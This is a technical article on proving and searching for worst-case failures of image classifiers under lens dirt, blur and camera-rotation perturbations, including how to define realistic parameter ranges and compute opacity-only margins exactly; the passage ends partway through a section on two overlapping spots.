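# Worst-case robustness of image classifiers to perturbations with a few physical parameters: what can be proved, searched for and reported

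## What the evaluation has to decide

An image classifier is a program, nowadays almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the types of traffic sign. It is robust if it keeps giving the right answer when something disturbs the picture. Most research on robustness considers disturbances that can change every pixel separately by a small amount. But a few physical quantities can often describe what disturbs a camera on a car or an aircraft, such as the opacity and position of dirt on the lens, or the angle by which the mount has turned. With so few quantities, it is reasonable to ask whether the classifier stays right in the worst case, meaning for every combination of values within stated limits. Sometimes a proof can answer this question. Often only a search for failures is feasible, and a search that finds none does not prove that there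 are none.

A spot of dirt on the lens can be described with a few numbers. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) observed in *Adversarial camera stickers* that a small opaque dot on the lens appears in the picture as a translucent patch. They described the patch by its colour, centre, radius, maximum opacity and the rate at which the opacity fades towards the rim. If the colour and the rate of fading are fixed, four numbers remain: the maximum opacity, the radius and the two coordinates of the centre. Each pixel under the spot becomes a mixture of its old value and the spot's colour, weighted by the opacity at that pixel.

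### The sign of one number

Write $x$ for the clean image and $\theta$ for the list of parameters. The perturbation family is the rule $T(x,\theta)$ that turns the clean image into the disturbed one. The parameter range $\Theta$ is the set of values that the classifier has to withstand: say, every opacity from 0 to 0.5, every radius up to 40 pixels and every position in the frame. The classifier computes a score $f_j$ for each class $j$ and answers with the class whose score is highest. If $y$ is the correct class, the margin is the score of $y$ minus the highest score of any other class, so the answer is right when the margin is positive (a tie counts as a failure). The worst-case margin of an image is the smallest margin over the whole range:

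$$m^*(x)=\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\Big[f_y(T(x,\theta))-\max_{j\neq y}f_j(T(x,\theta))\Big].$$

The evaluation has to determine whether the minimum margin is positive or negative. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), states the problem in the same way for perturbations that change each pixel separately, with one minimisation for each rival class. Any lower bound above zero proves the image safe, and any single $\theta$ with a negative margin proves it unsafe, so the minimum needs to be computed precisely only when it is close to zero.

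An industrial case has the same form. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) examined a network that detects new wildfires in airborne infrared images. A distant new fire is about the size of a pixel or smaller, and the optics blur it over a patch of five by five pixels. Four parameters describe the patch: two coordinates, a blur width and an intensity. The detection score must stay at or above the alarm threshold for every combination of these parameters within set limits, so the score minus the threshold replaces the margin.

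### Three verdicts

The evaluation reaches one of three verdicts for each image. A certificate proves that the classifier's answer is the same for every parameter value in the range. A counterexample is a parameter value in the range at which the classifier is wrong, for instance a spot of opacity 0.31 and radius 22 over the upper left corner of the sign. If the method produces neither, the image is unresolved.

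A certificate on its own shows only that the classifier's answer is stable. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks, that a stable answer can be confidently wrong across the whole range of perturbations. The evaluator can catch this on labelled test images, because an image that the classifier gets wrong through a clean lens already has a counterexample at opacity zero. This check isn't possible on the road, where images have no labels.

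An outsider can easily check a counterexample by drawing the spot on the image and running the classifier, whereas a certificate depends on the reasoning of the tool that issued it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the annual competition for such tools, which reflect this difference. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, an unresolved case earned none, and a wrong result lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply an input, and the organisers ran the network on it. Because computers round their arithmetic, a counterexample that missed the violation by no more than 0.0001 in the organisers' run kept its points, but it did not count as evidence against a tool that had reported a proof.

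Unresolved cases can outnumber resolved ones. Refaeli and colleagues posed 2,011 questions about the blurred fire, one for each background scene, with a limit of four hours apiece. They obtained 548 proofs and 212 counterexamples, and the other 1,251 questions timed out. The detector therefore meets the requirement on at least 27 per cent of the scenes and at most 89 per cent. Counterexamples took 44 seconds on average and proofs more than two hours, so most of the timeouts may be slow proofs, but a failure in a small corner of the range would also take long to find. A simpler requirement on the same network varies only the fire's intensity. The score must never fall below its starting value as the fire grows up to twice as intense. They resolved every question about this requirement within five minutes, with 1,134 proofs and 877 counterexamples.

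### Sound and complete methods

A method is sound if it never certifies an image that has a counterexample. Suppose the margin is 0.9 with no spot and at opacity 0.5, but −0.1 at opacity 0.25. A procedure that tests only the two ends and certifies the whole range is unsound. Testing more points makes the error rarer, but the procedure remains unsound unless it bounds how much the margin can change between them.

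A method is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a certificate or a counterexample. Suppose that, as the opacity $a$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the correct class scores $5-6a$ and its only rival scores $4-5a$. The margin is $1-a$, which never drops below 0.5, so the classifier is safe on this image. A crude method can bound each score separately: the correct class scores at least 2 and the rival at most 4, so the margin is at least −2. This method is sound because it never certifies an unsafe image, but it is incomplete because it doesn't account for both scores falling together and so can't certify this safe image. For scores that are linear in $a$, subtracting them first and then checking the margin at both ends of the range is sound and complete.

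The literature labels the errors in opposite ways. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, count a certificate as the positive result, so their sound method has no false positives. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) counts a violation as the positive result, so soundness rules out false negatives. Both claims mean that a sound method misses no failures.

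Complete verification can be slow. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that it is NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, the common kind that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For every known algorithm for such a problem, the running time can increase extremely fast as the network grows. Many tools therefore give up completeness for speed. *OccRob* (2023) keeps both properties for images with a covered region by using a solver for logical and arithmetic constraints.

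### A thin surface that reaches far

In the usual robustness question, each pixel may change by up to some small amount. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the permitted images fill a small 3,072-dimensional box around the clean image. The spot has four parameters, so the disturbed images lie on a curved surface of at most four dimensions in the same space. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, studied the corresponding surfaces for shifts, turns and changes of scale, which have one dimension for each free parameter.

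The surface is thin, but it reaches far from the clean image. A white spot of opacity 0.5 changes a black pixel by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A box large enough to hold the whole surface would have to allow changes of that size at every pixel, so it would contain the uniform grey image, whatever the clean image was. A classifier cannot label uniform grey as both a stop sign and a speed limit sign, so applying the small-box tools to this larger box fails for a reason unrelated to spots. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection for camera movements in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*: a large enough set of pixel changes may contain the disturbed images, but the resulting bounds are too loose to prove robustness.

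Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the pixel model is too weak in one respect, because real attackers do not limit themselves to tiny changes, and too strong in another, because it assumes they control every pixel. They still defend it as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. They may be right, but a certificate for tiny pixel changes does not cover the half-opaque spot.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of severity. Fawzi and Frossard compare an object that has shifted slightly with one that has moved and rotated much more. If neither overlaps the original object, both images are at the same pixel distance from the original image.

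Having few parameters can even change how hard the question is. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, considered a rectangular patch over an image and a network whose hidden units output only +1 or −1. If every pixel under the patch may take its own value, deciding whether some patch changes the network's answer is NP-complete. If the pixels must all share one value $c$, then for a fixed patch position the input to each unit in the first hidden layer is a straight-line function of $c$, so each unit flips at most once as $c$ rises. The flips divide the range of $c$ into intervals on which the network's answer is constant, and one test per interval settles the question in polynomial time. This argument requires units with binary outputs and a single free value. The timeouts in the wildfire study show that verification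 can still be hard with four parameters and an ordinary network.

### Worst case, average and probability

In a worst-case evaluation, a range is safe only if every parameter value in it is safe. Average-case and probabilistic evaluations also need a probability distribution over the range. An average-case evaluation measures the classifier's accuracy over random images and random spots. A probabilistic evaluation takes each image separately and checks whether the probability that the classifier is right, with the spot drawn from the distribution, meets a required level such as 99.9 per cent. The same average accuracy can give different probabilistic results. An average of 99 per cent, for example, may mean that every image fails under one spot in a hundred, or that one image in a hundred fails under every spot.

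Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, assigns worst-case robustness to malicious settings and probabilistic robustness to benign ones, where keeping the risk of failure below an acceptable threshold is enough. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls training against the worst case overly conservative and proposes robustness to most perturbations instead of all. Worst-case robustness is plainly the right measure against an attacker. Li, Schmidt and Kolter searched for the positions and colours of their dots, and in simulation the dots cut a classifier's accuracy on street signs from 64 to 18 per cent. An attacker can print that pattern, so it does not matter how rarely dirt would form it.

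For natural disturbances, the right measure depends largely on how often the disturbance changes. Vibration changes the camera angle from frame to frame, so if one angle in ten thousand causes an error, the next frame will probably correct it, and a probability is a sensible measure. Fog changes slowly, so errors under fog are likely to come in runs. A spot of dirt stays where it fell until someone cleans the lens. If one position in a thousand makes the classifier miss stop signs, about one spotted car in a thousand will keep missing them. The blur in the wildfire detector also persists, because manufacturing tolerances make it differ from sensor to sensor, and Refaeli and colleagues studied its worst case even though no adversary was involved. An average over images and spots is useful for comparing two classifiers or forecasting errors across a fleet, but it can hide a sign that the classifier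 gets wrong under nearly every spot.

The worst-case question is also useful where nobody has measured how dirt falls, because a certificate on a correctly classified image implies a 100 per cent probability of correct classification under every distribution on the range. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models and found that training against the worst case generally improved the probabilistic measure too, though it somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images. Training for the probabilistic measure did not generally improve worst-case robustness.

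Those models were tested against changes to individual pixels, where random trials almost never hit the worst case. A failing region that spans a tenth of the range of each of 3,072 pixel values fills only $10^{-3072}$ of the space. With four parameters, random trials come closer to the worst case. A failing region that spans a tenth of each parameter's range fills one ten-thousandth of the space, so tens of thousands of random samples will very probably hit it.

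### A fixed range or the largest safe one

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, distinguish two questions about robustness: how bad performance can get within a given budget of disturbance, and how large a budget it takes to degrade performance to a given level. For the lens, the first question is whether the classifier stays correct at every opacity up to 0.5, and the second is up to what opacity it stays correct. A written specification normally gives the range, so the evaluation has to answer the first question. A workshop deciding when a lens needs cleaning has to know the answer to the second.

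A tool that checks a fixed range can also find the largest safe range, because every part of a safe range is safe. Brau and colleagues describe this procedure, called bisection, for complete methods. If there is a counterexample among opacities up to 0.5, the next check covers opacities up to 0.25, and the one after that goes up to 0.125 or 0.375, depending on the result. Seven such halvings determine the limit to within 0.004. An incomplete method may leave a step unresolved, in which case the search gives only an opacity up to which the classifier is proved safe.

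With several parameters, "largest" needs a definition, because a pixel of radius and a hundredth of opacity have no common unit. The simplest solution is to fix the ratios between the parameters' limits and scale all the limits together. Fawzi and Frossard instead add up the small pixel changes along the shortest path from the original image to one whose label changes, staying on the surface formed by the transformed images. This gives one number per image, but their algorithm uses a grid of transformations, and the result is an estimate without a certificate.

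Repeating the fixed-range question for ranges of several sizes often gives the most readable result. Durand and colleagues did this for a handwritten-digit classifier and a camera that turns sideways. They certified 76 per cent of the test images for turns of up to 1 degree, 57 per cent for up to 3, 25 per cent for up to 5 and none for up to 10.

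## Defining the perturbation and its allowed range

A proof or a search applies to one exact rule $T(x,\theta)$ and range $\Theta$. If the rule generates spots that no lens produces, or the range leaves out spots that real dirt produces, an engineer may learn little about the camera even if every result is correct.

### The equation for a lens spot

For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, the mixing rule of Li and colleagues is

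$$T(x,\theta)_{ij}=(1-\alpha_{ij})\,x_{ij}+\alpha_{ij}\,\gamma,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\alpha_{\max}\exp\!\big(-d_{ij}^{\,\beta}\big),\qquad d_{ij}=\frac{(i-i_c)^2+(j-j_c)^2}{r^2}.$$

The colour $\gamma$ consists of three values between 0 and 1, for red, green and blue. The centre $(i_c,j_c)$ is a position in pixel coordinates and may lie between pixels. The number $d_{ij}$ is the squared distance from the centre, in units of the radius $r$. The opacity $\alpha_{ij}$ equals the maximum opacity $\alpha_{\max}$ at the centre and falls towards zero with distance from it, and the exponent $\beta$ determines how abruptly it falls.

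The spot extends beyond its radius $r$, since the opacity at that distance from the centre is still 37 per cent of its maximum, whatever the value of $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the opacity is 78 per cent of the maximum at half the radius and 2 per cent at twice the radius, so the spot looks like a soft blur. As $\beta$ grows, the spot approaches a disc with a sharp rim. A black spot with $\beta=1$ and a maximum opacity of 0.3 darkens a white pixel by one grey level, or 1/255, at about 2.1 times its radius. If its radius is 40 pixels, it therefore reaches 83 pixels from its centre, in a picture that may be only 224 pixels wide.

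If a black spot has opacity 0.3 at a pixel of brightness 0.8, the pixel's new value is $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0=0.56$. A white pixel at the same point would drop from 1 to 0.7, and a black pixel would stay at 0. In general, a spot of brightness $\gamma$ and opacity $\alpha_{ij}$ changes a pixel of brightness $x_{ij}$ by $\alpha_{ij}\,|\gamma-x_{ij}|$, so the same spot changes some pictures much more than others.

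### Why a larger pixel budget does not help

Studies of pixel-wise robustness commonly allow each pixel to change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The white pixel under the spot changes by almost ten times as much. Raising the limit to 0.3 would cover the spot, but as with the half-opaque spot, the enlarged box, often called a pixel-wise ball, would also contain images that no spot could produce.

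On a white surface, a soft black spot with radius 40 and maximum opacity 0.3 makes neighbouring pixels differ by at most 0.0064. The ball lets them differ by 0.3, about 47 times as much, which is enough to write a second numeral in grey on the white face of a speed limit sign. A classifier can be certified for the ball only if no such faint marking changes its prediction. The ball also contains images with lightened pixels, which a black spot cannot produce.

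### Fitting the equation to photographs

The equation also permits spots that no lens produces, so its parameters need limits. Li and colleagues obtained theirs from photographs. They printed a small opaque dot on a transparent sheet and used a fixed camera to photograph the same scene with and without the dot. They then searched for the parameter values that made the equation turn the clean photograph into the closest match for the one with the dot. They measured the match by structural similarity, a standard score for how alike two pictures look.

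This search needs a good starting point. If the simulated dot doesn't overlap the real one, a small shift in its position barely changes the score, so the score can't be used to decide which way to move it. They therefore started near the dot's known position. They chose the starting colour using a linear relation between printed and photographed values, fitted to 50 printed colours. They then adjusted the position, colour, opacity, fall-off and radius in turn.

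They did this for 50 dots and settled on one shared radius, one maximum opacity and one fall-off. They then kept these fixed, because a person with a printer can vary them only within a very narrow range. Only each dot's centre and colour could still vary, with ten colours to choose from and up to ten dots on a sticker. They also tried the equation with wide ranges, allowing radii from 1 to 60 pixels, any opacity and any colour. The resulting pattern fooled the classifier on 83 per cent of the street-sign images, but it was too opaque and needed colours that a transparent sticker cannot reproduce.

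An evaluation of natural dirt can adopt this procedure but needs its own values and colours. The existing fitted values describe printed dots on one camera. The ten colours are those with which a randomly placed dot most often misled a classifier, which suits an attacker but is unrelated to the colour of mud. The fit finds the closest picture the equation can make, which may still differ from the photograph. Measuring this difference on photographs not used in the fit would show how far the equation can be trusted.

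### Where real dirt departs from the equation

Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, give a more complete physical model. Dirt blocks part of the light from the scene, and it also scatters light from other directions, such as sunlight, into the camera. The recorded value of a pixel is

$$I_{ij}=a_{ij}\,x_{ij}+c\,b_{ij},$$

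where $a_{ij}$ is the share of the scene's light that gets through, $b_{ij}$ describes how strongly the dirt scatters at that point, and $c$ is the total light that reaches the lens from outside. The values of $a$ and $b$ belong to the camera and its dirt, whereas $c$ changes with the scene. The spot equation is the special case with $a=1-\alpha$ and $cb=\alpha\gamma$, so a fixed spot colour amounts to fixed outside light.

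To test the model, Gu and colleagues projected shifted checkerboards onto a scene and photographed it through a dirty lens. The black squares emit no light, so any light the camera records there is scattered. If the model is right, each pixel's brightest and darkest values should add up to its value when the projector shows plain white. The sum and the plain-white value agreed to within 0.6 per cent on average.

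The same dirt can therefore darken a picture on a dull day and brighten it when the sun is low. At opacity 0.3, the pixel of brightness 0.8 falls to 0.56 if the dirt scatters no light, and rises to 0.86 if it scatters as much light as a white spot would add. Stronger sunlight can raise it further. An evaluation with a black spot covers only the darkening. Adding the spot's brightness as a fifth parameter would cover both effects, but its limits have to come from the specified lighting conditions rather than the images, because light from outside the picture also reaches the lens.

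Real dirt can also blur and distort an image, which a mixture with a single colour does not do. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) sorts dirty image regions by how much remains visible. A little dust may alter colours or blur objects while lines stay intact, and a water drop can distort a region until nothing in it is recognisable. *GSRAIN* (2026), a method for simulating rain in driving scenes, notes that a raindrop is transparent and gets its colour mainly from light it refracts. Physical models of drops on glass reproduce this refraction. *Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* (2026) lists models that trace light rays through the drop, describe its surface with curves, or include gravity and surface tension. These models are more faithful, but they make $T$ much more complicated, and a proof has to account for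 every step of $T$.

Simpler models capture part of the effect. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) fills two to four random ellipses with a strongly blurred copy of the image, which imitates the blur but not the bending of light. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) draws each dust grain as a dark patch with random width, direction and depth. This allows elongated grains but adds two parameters, a second width and an angle, and it leaves out dust that brightens the image. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) takes the outlines of its dirt from masks in a collection of soiled-camera images and softens their edges. These shapes are more realistic than circles, but each mask is a single test, and there is no continuous range of shapes to prove anything about.

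A simulation may look convincing and still change the image in the wrong direction. Tan (2026), in *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice*, compared simulated disturbances with labelled street photographs, using whole-frame statistics such as contrast and sharpness. The first rain simulation drew falling streaks, which made images sharper, whereas real photographs in rain are softer. Tan rebuilt it with overcast light, a wet road, haze and droplets on the lens. The simulated glare brightened images, but photographs labelled as showing glare were darker than those taken in clear weather, and strengthening the simulated glare widened the gap. The comparison could not check simulated windscreen reflections, because a reflection affects too small an area to change the whole-frame statistics, which were the same with and without reflections. A lens spot is also local, so paired photographs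 like those of Li and colleagues are a better check.

### Choosing the range

The operational design domain of a system is the set of conditions under which it is specified to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. In aviation, guidance from the European regulator EASA requires applicants to demonstrate that testing covers this domain completely, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). For a car camera, the domain might include only certain roads and a maximum driving time between lens cleanings. Photographs taken through lenses after such journeys would then provide limits for the opacity, size and number of spots.

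Limits in physical units are the easiest to connect to the domain. Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) make this case in *SLAM Adversarial Lab* for software that locates a moving camera while mapping its surroundings. They describe rain in millimetres per hour and fog by visibility in metres, and object to labels such as "severity 3 out of 5". In their fog model, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera from distance $D$ at visibility $V$ is $\exp(-3.912\,D/V)$, and light scattered by the fog makes up the rest. With a visibility of 50 metres, a sign 25 metres away keeps 14 per cent of its contrast. If the car may drive only when visibility is at least 50 metres, the lower limit on $V$ is 50 metres. Their model of a dirty lens does not meet their own standard, because it measures severity by the number of particles, from 15 to 150, and their size in pixels.

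A perturbation with a fixed radius in pixels covers more of a low-resolution image than of a high-resolution one. The simulated glare in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, for example, has a radius of 150 to 300 pixels. For the lens spot, the size of the dirt on the glass is a better measure. On Li and colleagues' camera, a printed dot with a radius of 0.025 inches (0.64 mm) appeared as a spot with a radius of 40 pixels.

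Opacity is also easy to get wrong, because image files usually store brightness on a compressed scale, roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2. If dirt blocks 30 per cent of the light and scatters none, a stored value of 0.8 falls to about 0.68. A black spot with opacity 0.3 in the equation would lower it to 0.56, which corresponds to blocking about 54 per cent of the light. A laboratory measurement of dirt therefore needs conversion before it can serve as a limit on $\alpha_{\max}$.

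If the range is too narrow, the certificates remain true but don't cover everything that happens on the road. Suppose the range is limited to spots whose centres lie in the frame. A spot with a radius of 40 pixels whose centre lies 20 pixels outside the frame still darkens the edge of the picture, but no certificate applies to it. Similarly, if the range allows only one spot, no certificate applies to a picture with two.

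A range that is too wide makes counterexamples less informative. If it includes fully opaque spots large enough to hide the sign, every image will have a counterexample, but these will show only that a classifier can't read a hidden sign. Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026) address this in *PerturbationDrive*, a framework for testing driver assistance systems. For most of their perturbations, three assessors watched the strength increase until a person could no longer tell from the image how to drive. The maximum allowed strength is just below that point.

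Setting the limit by human eyesight keeps unreadable images out of the test, but the limit then doesn't reflect how much dirt can occur. If mud sometimes covers the whole sign, this will still happen on the road even if the range excludes it. The specification then needs a dirt detector that takes the camera out of use, and the range has to extend at least to the amount of dirt at which the detector reliably reacts. That amount may be hard to define. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* found the border between "transparent" and "semi-transparent" dirt ambiguous in the labels of an existing dataset and therefore redefined the classes.

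### Parameters that depend on each other

A range can also have the wrong shape. It usually consists of one interval for each parameter, with every combination allowed, even though some combinations may be impossible. Li and colleagues tried to make smaller spots by printing smaller dots, but below a certain size, the spot in the image became more transparent instead of shrinking further. The camera focuses on the distant scene, so a dot on the lens is far out of focus and blurs into a patch whose size depends on the optics. Halving the radius of a dot much smaller than this patch reduces the light it blocks to a quarter, but the patch stays nearly the same size.

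Suppose the smallest spot a camera can form has a radius of 30 pixels. The range in the running example, with every radius up to 40 pixels and every opacity up to 0.5, then includes many impossible spots. A counterexample with radius 22 and opacity 0.31, for instance, would not show that dirt on this camera can cause an error. A certificate for the whole range would still be valid, but it would be harder to obtain than one for only the possible spots. For opaque grains, the size of the grain on the glass is a better parameter, because the optics then determine both the radius and the opacity of the spot. This also reduces the number of parameters from four to three.

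If a physical law links two parameters, Stefani and colleagues remove the combinations that cannot occur or cannot matter. In their example, a system that prevents aircraft collisions, a large difference in altitude matters only if enough time remains for the aircraft to converge. Constraints of this kind removed about 60 per cent of the combinations. If the link is only statistical, a rare combination can still occur, and they would remove it only with the certification authority's consent. A worst-case evaluation should follow the same rule and include dirt near the top of a lens, for example, even though dirt seldom lands there.

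Rain has several linked effects. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) controls streaks, haze, reflections and puddles with a single intensity. Giving each effect an independent interval would allow heavy streaks over a dry road, a combination that occurs at most briefly. But a single intensity leaves out the wet road after the rain has stopped. It can also hide differences between cameras, because, as *GSRAIN* notes, the opacity of a falling drop depends on its size, its speed and the exposure time. It is safer to let each effect vary within a band around the value predicted from the intensity.

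### Details of the program

Two programs can follow the same description and produce different images, so implementation details are part of the definition too. One such detail is whether the centre of the spot may lie between pixels. Li and colleagues defined the centre's coordinates as real numbers but began their search on a grid with points 5 pixels apart. For the soft spot with radius 40 and opacity 0.3, moving the centre sideways by half a pixel changes a white pixel by at most 0.0032, less than one grey level. For a disc with a sharp rim, the same move can change a pixel at the rim by the full 0.3. Checking all whole-pixel positions is therefore nearly the same as checking all positions for the soft spot, but not for the disc.

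The definition must also specify how overlapping spots combine. Li and colleagues apply them one after another, so two black spots of opacity 0.3 reduce a white pixel from 1 to $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. Hefny and colleagues use only the more opaque spot at each pixel, which leaves the pixel at 0.7.

Some disturbances, such as glare, can push a pixel beyond the brightest value a camera can record, though the lens spot can't because it averages two permitted values. The glare in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* adds between 1 and 1.5 times full brightness at its centre, and the program then clips everything above white to white. Without clipping, the classifier would receive values of up to 2.5 times full brightness, and a counterexample containing values above full brightness would be meaningless. Rounding has a smaller effect. A camera with 256 brightness levels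 can't store 0.56 and records 143/255 instead. A proof about unrounded images covers the rounded ones only if it allows every pixel an extra change of up to half a grey level.

When the camera turns, the program calculates where each pixel of the new image lay in the old one. In an example from Durand and colleagues, that position is row 34.4, column 53.5. Their program uses bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, here with weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Taking the nearest pixel instead would make the value jump as the angle changes.

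A camera turn also brings into view parts of the scene that the original image does not contain. The program has to fill in these parts, which is called padding. Durand and colleagues compared five kinds of padding on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 100 test images and sideways turns of the camera. The table gives the percentage of images with a certificate.

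| Padding | Turns up to 2.5° | Turns up to 5° |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black | 34 | 7 |
| Grey | 33 | 7 |
| Nearest edge pixel repeated | 42 | 8 |
| Image reflected at the edge | 42 | 9 |
| Opposite side of the image | 35 | 7 |

With the same classifier and rotations, switching between black and reflected padding changed the result for the smaller range by eight images in a hundred. Durand and colleagues attribute the lower figures to the stark borders, which make the images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Filling the empty areas with pixels from the opposite side of the image probably does little better than black, because it usually leaves a visible seam. The choice between black and reflected padding made no difference for their traffic-sign networks, because they could not certify any images with either.

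Reflection gives the higher figure, 42 per cent, but a turned camera would not see a reflected border, so that figure is not necessarily closer to the truth. If the original frames are wider than the classifier's input, the evaluator can avoid the problem by rotating the whole frame before cropping it, so that real pixels fill the border.

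## Checking opacity, position and size exactly

How hard it is to find the worst case depends on which of the spot's parameters vary. If only the opacity varies, an evaluator can compute the worst-case margin of many networks exactly, often within seconds. The colour can also vary, with some extra computation. Position, radius and a second spot are harder to include because the image is no longer linear in the parameters.

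### Opacity alone

Fix the position, radius, colour and fall-off of the spot, and write $a$ for its maximum opacity. The opacity at each pixel is then $a\,k_{ij}$, where $k_{ij}=\exp(-d_{ij}^{\,\beta})$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and the spot equation becomes

$$T(x,a)_{ij}=x_{ij}+a\,k_{ij}\,(\gamma-x_{ij}).$$

Every pixel value changes at a constant rate as $a$ rises. The image therefore moves along a straight line when we treat it as a point with one coordinate for each pixel value.

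Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, show how to compute exactly what a network of ReLU units does along such a line. The input to each unit in the first hidden layer has the form $p+qa$, with constants $p$ and $q$, so the unit switches on or off at most once, at $a=-p/q$. These switching points, called breakpoints, divide the range of $a$ into intervals. Within an interval, every first-layer output is linear in $a$, so the inputs to the second layer are linear too, and the same formula gives the second layer's breakpoints. After the last layer, every class score is linear in $a$ on each of the resulting intervals.

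Convolution and batch normalisation add no breakpoints because they are linear operations with a constant added. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, adds one wherever a different value becomes the largest. Smooth units such as tanh curve without breakpoints, so the method does not apply to networks that contain them, including many newer image classifiers.

On each interval the margin is one linear function minus the largest of several others. Its graph can only bend downwards, so its lowest point is at an end of the interval. The method therefore only needs to compute the margin at the breakpoints and at the two ends of the range. If all these values are positive, the image has a certificate. If any value is zero or negative, the opacity at that point is a counterexample. Apart from rounding errors, the method is sound and complete.

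### A spot that is worst at half strength

Suppose a black spot covers a white pixel, whose brightness falls to $p=1-a$, and a small network computes the margin from this pixel with two hidden units:

$$m=1-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.8-p)+8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-p).$$

Substituting $p=1-a$ gives

$$m(a)=1-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-0.2)+8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-0.5),\qquad 0\le a\le 0.7.$$

The margin stays at 1 up to the breakpoint at 0.2, falls with slope −4 up to the breakpoint at 0.5, and then rises with slope 4.

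| Opacity | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Margin | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The classifier is right with a clean lens and under the darkest spot, but it fails at every opacity from 0.45 to 0.55. Testing only opacity 0.7, on the assumption that the strongest disturbance is the worst, misses the failure, and so does testing 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A grid with steps of 0.1 or less would find it, but nobody knows the width of the failing interval in advance. The exact method needs only four evaluations, at 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. It also gives the largest safe range, which is every opacity below 0.45.

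Sotoudeh and Thakur found a failure of this kind in a network that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They varied the distance of an intruder approaching head-on. At almost every distance in one range, the network advised a weak left turn, but the exact analysis revealed a band in which it advised a strong left turn. None of the sampled distances fell in this band.

### How many pieces a line has

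In the worst case, the number of intervals grows by a factor of about the layer width with every hidden layer, so three hidden layers of 1,000 units each could produce a billion intervals. Trained networks produce far fewer, because most of their units never switch along a given line.

Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the intervals on lines from an all-black picture to CIFAR-10 photographs. An image follows such a line when a black film over the whole lens fades from opacity 1 to 0. The average was about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 intervals per line for three convolutional networks. A spot that covers only part of the picture and reaches only half opacity would probably produce fewer.

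The computation often took seconds, even for networks with more than 60,000 units. It took over an hour on large networks for ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs, mainly because of their big max-pooling layers. Storing intermediate results for thousands of breakpoints in such networks often took hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so the program had to divide the line into shorter stretches. Networks trained to resist pixel changes had up to five times fewer intervals for the same change in the image, so checking them also takes less computation.

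### Letting the colour vary

If the spot is grey with brightness $c$, and both $a$ and $c$ may vary, the pixel equation contains their product:

$$T(x,a,c)_{ij}=x_{ij}-a\,k_{ij}\,x_{ij}+k_{ij}\,ac.$$

The image is no longer linear in the two parameters. But $c$ appears only in the product, so a new variable $b=ac$ can replace it. The equation is then linear in $a$ and $b$:

$$T(x,a,b)_{ij}=x_{ij}-k_{ij}\,x_{ij}\,a+k_{ij}\,b,\qquad 0\le b\le a\le a_{\text{limit}}.$$

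Since $c$ lies between 0 and 1, $b$ lies between 0 and $a$. Conversely, every such pair with $a>0$ corresponds to the colour $c=b/a$, so the substitution leaves the set of images unchanged. The pairs form a triangle whose corners are the clean image, the darkest black spot and the strongest white spot.

$b$ is the brightness the dirt adds at the centre of the spot. Strong sunlight can add more than a white spot would, so the evaluator can raise the upper limit on $b$ above $a$ to cover it, and the equation stays linear. If a pixel then exceeds full brightness, the camera clips it to white. Clipping a value $v$ at 1 gives $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-v)$, so an extra layer of ReLU units in front of the classifier can represent the clipping.

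With two variables, the network divides the triangle into polygons instead of intervals, and the margin is lowest at one of their corners. A spot with separate red, green and blue values needs three variables in place of $b$, each between 0 and $a$. The image is still linear in all four variables, but there can be many more pieces.

### Position, radius and a second spot

As the spot moves past a pixel, the opacity there rises and falls along a bell-shaped curve, because $k_{ij}$ is the exponential of a power of the squared distance from the centre. No finite number of straight pieces reproduces this curve exactly. The same is true of the curve traced by varying the radius, which enters the same exponential.

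A second spot causes a different problem. Two black spots whose opacities at a white pixel are $a_1$ and $a_2$ leave it at

$$(1-a_1)(1-a_2)=1-a_1-a_2+a_1a_2.$$

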